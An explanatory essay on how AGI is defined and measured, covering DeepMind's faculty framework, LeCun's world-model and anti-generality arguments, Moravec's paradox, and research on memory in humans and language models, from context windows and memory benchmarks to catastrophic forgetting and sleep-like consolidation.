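Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected it by 2030 at the latest, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where models had gone in two years from struggling with high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem. They improved this quickly because a proof is easy to check and the models can try many ideas. He thinks AI research is similar, since researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, so he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

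Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he maintained his criticism of the models themselves, saying that they still lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects the gap to close through systems that are narrow but very good at AI research. These systems would make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and their successors would be general in the way people are.

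Patel has therefore changed his view of the future but not his diagnosis of current models. One of his examples became dated quickly, however. He said that people master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI does, but GPT-6 Astra, with one harness, had already come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

### DeepMind's ten faculties and its human baseline

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

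Here, learning means acquiring knowledge or a skill, and memory means keeping it. A system that can recall what it knows but cannot update it has failed at learning, while one that takes in a new fact but loses it a week later has failed at memory. The learning faculty includes learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice, most of which the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI* leave out. The memory faculty includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk at the shop, and discarding outdated information. Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should retain what it learns over time, whereas many current systems learn only in training or within the context window.

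They propose to measure all this in three stages. Evaluators would first give a system many private tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty. *A Definition of AGI* relies largely on thresholds from existing tests, some of them demanding. For example, a system has to reach the 90th percentile of people to get full marks on induction, so many well-educated adults would lose points.

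The plan does not combine its scores into a total. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Their example of a broadly capable system scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which few people would manage. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do so. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would. A slightly below-average result on one faculty is therefore weak evidence against a machine's generality, since most people would have one too. A score of zero on something nearly everyone can do is much stronger evidence.

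So far the plan has produced no scores. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities.

### Objections to measuring machines this way

*A Definition of AGI* gives every domain a weight of 10% because Hendrycks and colleagues did not know which abilities matter most in an AI system, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights affect the total considerably. Doubling the weight of storage and reducing the others to make room would have lowered GPT-5's score to about 51%. But the case about memory depends only on GPT-5's zero for storage, which is the same under any weighting.

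A more serious problem is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how scores vary together among people, but Henning notes that it does not explain why. People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI. For example, Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test of reasoning, when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Low scores on the images were therefore largely due to poor vision.

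Memory tests have the same weakness. Repeating a phone number after two days is hard for a person because human memory fades, but it is trivial for a system that can save the number to a file. The difficult part for a machine may be deciding what to save and recognizing when it matters. Testing the model without tools avoids the trivial case, but the score then applies only to the model, not to the product people use.

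Others accept that the models lack human-style memory but see this as an engineering problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. In 2026 he told Patel that the difference between how models and humans learn probably does not matter, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. thezvi also asks what would happen to lessons learned on the fly if a new model arrived every two months. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that for most practical purposes models can use context and saved memories instead of changes to their weights, though its proposal for training them to do so is an untested sketch.

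If notes and long contexts let a system learn a job, the claim that it cannot keep learning will be false, even though its weights never change. But engineers expecting to find a solution does not mean that today's systems can already keep learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December, the weights of released models still normally stay fixed, so his prediction can come true only if some form of memory outside the weights is good enough.

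## The case that physical skill counts, and the case that no intelligence is general

Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their definition of AGI, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Yann LeCun thinks current AI falls furthest short in the physical world. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He also thinks human intelligence is too specialized to be a standard of generality, so he rejects AGI as a goal.

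### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. AI researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of evolutionary experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, buttoning a shirt is a greater feat than solving a crossword, but people underrate it because natural selection has refined the old skills until they take no effort. Abstract thought feels hard because people are still bad at it.

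Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. If a sample had 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. But researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those 50 tasks, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that researchers cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012.

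Like Patel, Narayanan suspects that AI does well wherever a computer can check many attempts quickly. The mathematical breakthroughs later in 2026 fit this suggestion, but they fit less well with his remark that AI reasoning in scientific research was still largely unsolved. The paradox is therefore a poor guide to which abilities machines will gain next, though they may still lag at physical tasks today.

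### LeCun's challenge

In July 2026 LeCun said that AI still could not learn to drive a car in hours, as a teenager does, and that no robot could do the chores a ten-year-old can do when first asked. He also said that no robot was as smart as a cat.

The car and chores examples are more about learning than finished skill. Driverless cars are already on the road, and Narayanan considers them much safer than human drivers, but Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The comparison with a teenager is not quite fair, since she has spent some sixteen years seeing and moving before her first lesson. LeCun wants machines to have such background knowledge too. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggests that language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems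 without prior training.

LeCun thinks the machines lack a world model. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he describes this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A person or machine with such a model can search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, even in a new situation. This definition is stricter than the one used by Chen and colleagues, which requires a world model to predict but not to plan.

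Acting also helps to build the model. LeCun describes eight-month-old babies who throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. Most infants learn that objects fall between six and ten months of age. A baby who drops a toy can test a prediction without waiting for a toy to fall by itself. LeCun accepts that observation can be enough, since astronomers predict the paths of planets they cannot move. His argument supports the need for action more than the need for a body, because a language model can also test a prediction by writing a program and running it.

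### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun's technical explanation is that methods suited to discrete symbols do not carry over to data that are continuous, noisy and high-dimensional (made up of a very large number of values). A language model gives each entry in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, so with 100,000 entries, its prediction is a list of 100,000 numbers. Such a list would be impossibly long for video, because even a tiny gray image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256<sup>4096</sup> possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Many details of the next frame, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree, also cannot be predicted from earlier frames. Many groups have cut frames into small squares and treated the squares like words, but LeCun says this "doesn't work that well".

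His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and a second network makes its predictions about that description. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure while ignoring the position of every molecule. Training can fail if the encoder learns to give every video the same description, because the predictions will then always be correct but contain no information about the video.

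LeCun has another argument, which also applies to text. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word and can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-word answer would be right less than 1% of the time. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, repeats the argument. But the argument depends on the model never correcting a mistake, and today's models do correct mistakes. Otherwise they could hardly produce long proofs that pass a computer's check.

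### What video generators learn about physics

The main reply to LeCun is that a system can generate video without listing every possible frame. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible video remains. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann agrees with LeCun that the physical world differs from language and that simply predicting the next pixels fails, because the images soon turn into noise. To address this, his group uses a training method that builds on diffusion.

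A generator might still copy the look of motion without learning any physics. Esmati, Nath and colleagues tested this in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), using clips of physically possible and impossible events. They ran three diffusion models backwards, from each finished clip to noise, and recorded the networks' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the possible clips from the impossible ones using only that activity. The probe was right 81.27% of the time with one of the generators, against 71.36% with a version of V-JEPA 2, a video model of the kind LeCun favors. Probing the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the information must have arisen inside the generators.

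Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found the reverse order on a different test. It uses pairs of similar clips with opposite answers, and the probe has to judge both correctly. With a probe that could follow changes over time, V-JEPA scored 95.0% and the generator LTX-Video 83.0%. With a linear probe, LTX-Video led slightly, 50.2% to 47.5%. On a second test, VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the video, scored highest, at 73.9%. This is some evidence against LeCun's view, because VideoMAE predicts the kind of detail he thinks a model should ignore.

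*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that probes measure what a classifier can extract from a model, not what the model uses. Esmati and colleagues note that generators can contain a clear signal of physical plausibility and still produce videos that break the same physical laws. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested models without probes and found that those predicting abstract descriptions distinguished possible from impossible events, while those predicting pixels performed closer to chance. The evidence therefore favors LeCun on how reliably today's video generators apply physics, but it contradicts any claim that generating video teaches a model no physics.

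Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, calls LeCun's division between language models and world models "unnecessarily binary". A language model is formally a world model whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token, but this does not make a falling glass any easier to predict. Robot developers use both kinds of model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes robot policies that start from either a model of images and language or a video model and are then trained further to output movements. Neither text nor video records touch, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers essential to dexterity.

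### The coffee test

The best-known physical test of general intelligence is the coffee test, which people usually credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which means finding the coffee and a mug, working out how the coffee maker operates, and pouring the water without spilling it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the test as a reminder that intelligence takes more than language and that people adapt well to places they have never seen.

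The test is a loose measure. It has no agreed number of kitchens, time limit or allowance for breakages, and a failure could be due to poor vision, poor dexterity or a bad plan. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a broader standard, that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the work people get paid for, including plumbing and cooking.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that definitions of AGI dropped the physical requirement when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and later doing whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

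### The argument that people are specialists

LeCun objects to AGI as a goal for reasons separate from his complaints about robots. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He thinks people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them (Fast Company, 2025). His favorite example is chess, where a $30 gadget can beat people because they lack the memory to search through enough sequences of moves.

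Goldfeder and colleagues developed this view in February 2026 into five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. Researchers should aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), with self-supervised learning (in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data) and world models as promising ways to reach it.

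Some use Moravec's paradox to argue that no intelligence is general. They argue that people walk easily and play chess badly because they evolved to survive, so what feels like general ability is specialized skill in tasks that mattered to their ancestors. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

They argue that a definition must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions fall short. They find Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats a human range of abilities as general. They argue that *Levels of AGI* requires high performance on more tasks than any system with finite resources could master. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and measuring this would require tests for an ever-growing list of jobs.

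SAI is an intelligence that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. It is measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The paper does not define "useful", so evaluators cannot tell which non-human tasks to include. Measuring speed alone also favors a system that starts with most of the skill built in, a problem Chollet's formula avoids by accounting for prior knowledge. And a machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do would be general by almost anyone else's standard. LeCun partly accepts this. He told Manyika that he objects to the word "general", but has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

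The mathematical argument that no intelligence is general is the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a system sees ten days of weather and has to predict whether it will rain on the eleventh. If every possible sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely, the chance of rain on the eleventh day is 50% whatever the first ten were like, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average. Real weather has patterns, and a method that exploits them does better. The theorem rules out an intelligence that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at the wide range of problems people meet, many of which share patterns.

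Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist, because tasks compete for a system's limited capacity. They cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that problem alone. But they make an exception for general systems with specialized parts, and many large models may qualify. In Playground's index of robot control, general-purpose language models ranked above the dedicated robot models, which is a partial counterexample to the argument.

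Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also denies that general intelligence exists. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children are flexible and learn fast, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Catastrophic forgetting is a similar conflict in neural networks. Such a trade-off limits how well one mind can both learn and plan, but most adults do both reasonably well.

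### Hassabis's answer

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that in principle, with enough time, memory and data, a general system could learn anything a Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) can compute. He considers both human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

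Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair objection to an argument that assumes unlimited resources. An old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's example of inventing chess is more persuasive because it concerns what people have done with the brains they have. They learned chess, calculus and aircraft design even though evolution did not prepare them for any of these.

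Hassabis also did not mean that AI had already reached this generality. At Davos in January 2026, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs (Fortune, 2026).

### A robot that passed every household test

If a robot could make coffee in strangers' kitchens, fold laundry, change beds and pass every other household test it was set, those who consider physical skill central to intelligence would count this as a major advance. LeCun, however, could reasonably ask how the robot had learned. His challenge is to do a chore when first asked, and a robot whose makers had spent years training it on these chores would pass the coffee test without meeting that challenge. A better test would be a job its makers had not thought of, such as rehanging a wardrobe door.

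Goldfeder and colleagues would still not call the robot generally intelligent, because they argue that even people are not. They would want to know how quickly it learned the next job, and whether it could learn to do that job better than a person. They would not mind if it knew nothing about proteins, because they think different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry. Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, would also expect it to understand a novel.

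## Whether models can form lasting memories from one experience

Someone who has read a novel once can usually recount the plot a week later but could hardly recite a page of it. Most human memories of single experiences likewise keep a great deal but lose the exact wording, and they sometimes include things that never happened. To match people, a machine would have to remember single experiences this well, but it would not need perfect recall.

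### What people keep after one look

Lionel Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973) measured how many pictures people can remember after seeing each one once. Volunteers looked at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, 2,000 a day for five days. They later saw pairs of one old and one new picture, and picked the old one 83% of the time. Some of those correct answers were guesses. A person who remembers a share *p* of the pictures and guesses the rest will get *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 right, so a score of 0.83 means that *p* is 0.66. The volunteers had therefore kept some trace of about 6,600 pictures.

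In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues tested whether people remember details of objects they have seen once or might keep only a vague sense of having seen them. Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and then tried to pick the object they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 92% of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 88% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet open instead of closed.

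In both experiments, participants saw the right answer on the screen, and recall without such a prompt is much harder. Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables in the 1880s and found that relearning a list after a day took only about a third less effort than learning it the first time. People forget exact wording even faster. Jacqueline Sachs reported in 1967 that within half a minute of hearing a sentence, listeners were poor at noticing changes to its form alone, though they could still tell when its meaning had changed.

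People's memories also change after the event. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they either "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later, 32% of those who had read "smashed into" remembered seeing broken glass, though the film showed none, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit".

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, the longest list in the test. The models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks, which included retelling a story and finding routes on a memorized map. Telling them to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. But the people could no longer see the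 material when they answered, while the models still had it in their context windows, so the models were doing something closer to rereading than remembering.

### Two speeds of learning in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a theory of how the brain learns from single events without damaging what it already knows. In this theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual events quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many events have in common.

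Their evidence included a small artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to get other animals wrong. Mixing penguin examples with the old ones slowed its learning but preserved its earlier knowledge. A brain with only a fast learner would keep overwriting what it already knew, while one with only a slow learner would need to meet Henrik dozens of times to remember him.

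According to the theory, the hippocampus supplies the mixture by replaying recent events to the neocortex, much of it during sleep. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues stress that this transfer reorganizes what a person learned during the day into more general knowledge. In 2016 Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory to allow the neocortex to learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge.

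A language model's training is a good counterpart to the slow system, but the model also needs a way to capture a single event and keep it. Suppose that in March a user asks a chat assistant to shorten an email to her son's school, in which she says she can't make the hummus for a class picnic because sesame gives her hives. In June she asks the same assistant for a noodle salad recipe. Many noodle salads contain sesame oil, and a friend who had read the email might well remember to leave it out.

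### Keeping the fact in the context window

If she asks for the recipe in the same conversation, the email may still be in the context window, where the model can reach it through attention. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes attention as a mechanism for looking back at earlier input and prioritizing what is relevant.

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what the model needs at the current position, the key represents what an earlier token can be matched on, and the value carries that token's content. The network multiplies the current query by each earlier key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score *s* for each earlier token. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

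share of token *i* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) ÷ sum of exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) over all the tokens

Finally, it blends the values in these proportions. When the model writes the list of ingredients, the token "sesame" in the email may get a high score, so the allergy affects which ingredient comes next. One mention is enough, even if nothing in March marked the sentence as important.

A long context window makes it harder to focus attention on one token. Suppose "sesame" scores 10 and every other token scores 0. "Sesame" gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 2% among a million. Real models run many attention operations in parallel and can learn to produce larger gaps between scores, so training can largely overcome the problem.

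In early 2026, models with equally long context windows still differed widely in how well they used them. In MRCR v2, a demanding test, a very long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. An older model, GPT-5.2, had looked almost perfect, partly because nobody could test it beyond its 256,000-token window.

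Tests like this one specify what the model should look for, but a request for noodle salad doesn't mention allergies. *UTILMEM* (2026) cites earlier findings that irrelevant text distracts models and that they may underuse a piece of evidence because of its position in the context window. *Reconstructing the Right Episode* (2026) uses a test closer to the allergy case. In this test, SCALE-QA, the answer to a question depends on a condition mentioned earlier in one long conversation on mixed topics. One example asks which language-processing program to use. Systems that searched the conversation for matching passages found only fragments of the relevant discussion and chose BERT-Large or DistilBERT, which violated the condition. A system that first reconstructed the whole episode chose FastText, which met it.

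Attention also takes a lot of computation. In its standard form, the network compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. This is one reason harnesses compact long conversations into summaries. The summary of a chat about a school picnic may well read "user wanted a shorter, friendlier email", with no mention of a sesame allergy. Attention then cannot recover the allergy, because the tokens that mentioned it are no longer in the window.

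Wang and colleagues produced this kind of loss deliberately. They let a model read the material and write up to four short notes, then made it answer from the notes alone. The model forgot much more, and its scores came closer to human scores, especially on the short-term tasks. The effect depended on the model and the task. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, the notes brought Llama 3 8B much closer to human scores but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. Even when the scores matched, the models did not always forget the same things as people. A person might remember the hives because they sound unpleasant, while a model writing a summary has to judge in advance which details will matter later.

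### Writing it down outside the model

A conversation that ends takes its context window with it, so anything the assistant is to use months later has to be somewhere else. External memory usually works in four steps:

1. **Writing.** The software saves the conversation itself, or a model picks out facts and saves them as notes, such as "user is allergic to sesame".
2. **Indexing.** A second network turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software may also attach a date and the names of the people involved.
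3. **Retrieving.** When the June request arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the notes with the closest ones and puts perhaps ten of them into the context window.
4. **Using.** The model reads the notes and writes the recipe.

The system can fail to account for the allergy at any of these steps. The model may save nothing about sesame, because the task was to shorten an email. It may save the fact under "school picnic", where a search about dinner is unlikely to find it. Because "noodle salad" and "hives" have little in common, ten notes about her favorite pasta dishes may rank above the one about her allergy. Even if the note reaches the context window, the model may still add tahini, which is sesame paste. If writing, retrieving and using the note each succeed 90% of the time, independently, she gets a safe recipe only about 73% of the time.

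Some products avoid the search by placing a short user profile at the start of every conversation. This works well for a few important facts but not for years of detail. Notes can also go out of date. If a doctor later finds that she has outgrown the allergy, the system has to replace the old note instead of keeping two that contradict each other.

Researchers have begun to measure these failures separately. *EvalMem* (2026) distinguishes between finding only part of the evidence, finding something on the right topic that doesn't answer the question, and answering wrongly despite having the evidence. *MemOps* (2026) treats memory as a series of operations and checks whether a system carries out each one. It also describes a test of group conversations in which a plain search matched more elaborate memory systems, probably because those systems discarded useful cues when they wrote their notes.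 Keeping the original messages as well as the notes might therefore work better.

### How well memory systems score

The most widely used tests of conversational memory are LongMemEval and LoCoMo. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LongMemEval as 500 questions about a user's past sessions with an assistant. Some require the system to combine information from several sessions, work out when something happened or use the latest version of a fact that has changed. Others ask about something the user never mentioned, and the system should decline to answer. The usual version of LoCoMo has 1,540 questions on ten conversations, each hundreds of turns long.

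Scores on LongMemEval are now high. *MemStrata* (2026) reports that its memory system of the same name answered 463 of the 500 questions correctly (92.6%), while a rival system, Letta, answered 438 (87.6%) with the same model reading the retrieved text. Of the 78 questions that at least one system got wrong, both got 21 wrong. The developers had worked with the test while building MemStrata, which may have raised its score. *D²ACCI* (2026) reports 90.93% for its own system and cites 94.4% for Mem0, a commercial product.

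Small differences between these figures mean little. *D²ACCI* warns that Mem0's result is not directly comparable with its own, because the two teams used different models to answer, different instructions for the grader and different limits on how much text to retrieve. The grader is also a language model. *EvalMem*'s grader agreed with trained people on 96.7% of 120 answers, so a lead of two or three points could easily come from the grading.

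LongMemEval also became easier for a reason unrelated to memory systems. Current models can read the whole history before each answer, because the past sessions in the standard version total roughly 115,000 tokens, about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's context window. The test still shows whether a system can use what a user said long ago, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would do after five years of daily conversations.

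LoCoMo compared models with people and, according to *MemOps*, found that the models of the time performed well below humans, particularly on the order of events and on trick questions. The 2026 LongMemEval results include no human score, so we don't know whether an attentive person would score above or below 92.6%.

All these questions concern conversations that somebody else wrote. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a system on its own experience. After an AI agent plays a game, a program generates about 80 questions from the record of that session, such as whether the agent's food first ran low before it first collected wood. The program can compute every correct answer from the full record.

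GPT-5.1 scored 49.7% on the text games when it answered from its context window, and 49.9% with a memory module called A-MEM. In a game with pictures, the module slightly lowered its score, from 43.8% to 42.1%. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gained more, rising from 44.9% to 51.9% on the text games. Another module, Mem0, reduced GPT-5.1's score on simple factual questions from 76.7% to 43.4%, but raised its score on questions about things that had never happened from 46.9% to 92.1%. A system that has lost most of its record will often say that it has no answer, which is the correct response to questions of the second kind.

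These scores are hard to compare with human memory because the test is more like searching a log than using the episodic memory that psychologists study. One sample question asks how many wooden swords the player had at step 120. A person remembers the moment the zombies arrived, but she doesn't number her steps or count her swords at each one.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and in language models, holds that the models have no "lived episodic memory" of events they experienced themselves. This claim concerns the kind of memory, not performance. A system that saved the March email with its date could report what happened and when, which is all the recipe requires.

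### Why one lesson does not stick in the weights

A model's weights seem the natural place for a lasting memory, since they already hold everything it learned in training. Anyone with access to the weights can run a training step on a single sentence stating a new fact, but one step usually teaches the model too little about the fact and can disturb too much else.

The step makes particular words more likely in a particular setting. After training on the March email, the model is more likely to continue "sesame brings me out in" with "hives". The June request contains none of these words, and the right response is to leave sesame out. Nothing in the training sentence connects it to that request. *The Reversal Curse*, a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, gives an example of this limit. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*.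 When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights. A network with only two weights is enough to show how.

Suppose the network's score determines whether a noodle salad gets sesame oil, with 1 meaning "add the oil" and −1 meaning "leave it out". The network has one weight for "noodle dish" and one for "this user", and the score is the sum of the weights that apply. The weights start at 1 and 0, so everyone gets sesame oil. For this user the score should be −1 but is 1, an error of −2. With a step size of 0.5, the program adds 0.5 × (−2) = −1 to both weights, because both contributed to the score.

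| | Weight for "noodle dish" | Weight for "this user" | Score for other people | Score for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step on the allergy | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| After ten more rounds of mixed practice | 0.94 | −1.94 | 0.94 | −1 |

After one training step on the new example, the network leaves sesame oil out of her recipe, but it can no longer predict whether anyone else's should include it. Each round of mixed practice consists of one step on an old example and one on the new example. After ten rounds, the network has nearly recovered its old knowledge and still leaves the oil out for her. The penguin experiment shows the same effect on a larger scale. A large model has billions of weights, so most facts overlap less than these two do. But new training can also damage far more knowledge, and a developer can't rehearse all of it for every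 new sentence.

Experiments on real models also show the first problem, that models learn little from direct training. Behrouz and colleagues trained a model on a short encyclopedia passage, then asked it questions without showing the passage again. It answered 33.4% correctly, compared with 31.9% for a model that had not been trained on the passage.

### Study notes and artificial sleep

Students who want to remember a chapter often rewrite it in their own words and test themselves. In 2025, researchers at MIT applied this idea to models with a method called SEAL. *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, in The Brighter Side of News, explains that the model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a program then trains it on those statements. Through trial and reward, the model learns to write notes that most improve its later answers. From the March email,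 it might write that the user can't eat hummus, that tahini is unsafe for her, and that a salad for her needs a different oil, which are connections the original sentence doesn't make.

With SEAL, accuracy on the passage questions rose to 46.7%, but the model still did worse on earlier passages as it took in new ones. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that without some explicit way of retaining knowledge, a model that modifies itself may overwrite valuable information.

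Google's "sleep" framework is meant to solve both problems. Behrouz and colleagues first posted a version in September 2025, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider public on October 27, 2026. It divides the network into blocks of weights that change at different speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) had presented this approach as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. While the model is "awake", the fast blocks absorb new material. From time to time, the model stops taking input and "sleeps" in two stages.

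In the first stage, called consolidation, the software activates unused weights in a slower block. The enlarged network then learns to reproduce the output of the network before it was enlarged. The new knowledge gets its own weights, so it interferes less with the old. In the second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material about what it has recently learned, and reinforcement learning selects the material that helps.

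On the passage questions, the sleep method scored 48.9% when the model studied one passage at a time and 46.2% when it studied 200 together, slightly ahead of SEAL both times. Without the practice material produced by dreaming, the single-passage score fell to 35.7%, so that material accounts for most of the gain. In another test, models learned to translate from two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied on its context window did well on either language alone but lost most of its gains when it learned both in sequence. The model with the most sleep stages kept nearly all of its gains.

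These are advances in reducing forgetting, but the one-shot memory results are modest. Even after sleep, the model wrongly answers more than half of the questions about a passage that a person could read in a minute. The network also needs spare weights at each consolidation, and two languages are a short sequence compared with what a person learns over a working life.

### Synapse and the invented future

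To test whether a model has stored a new fact, researchers need one that wasn't in its training data. Real news soon ends up there, so they usually teach the model something false instead, such as that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania. But this conflicts with other things the model has learned about Britain, including its place in European football.

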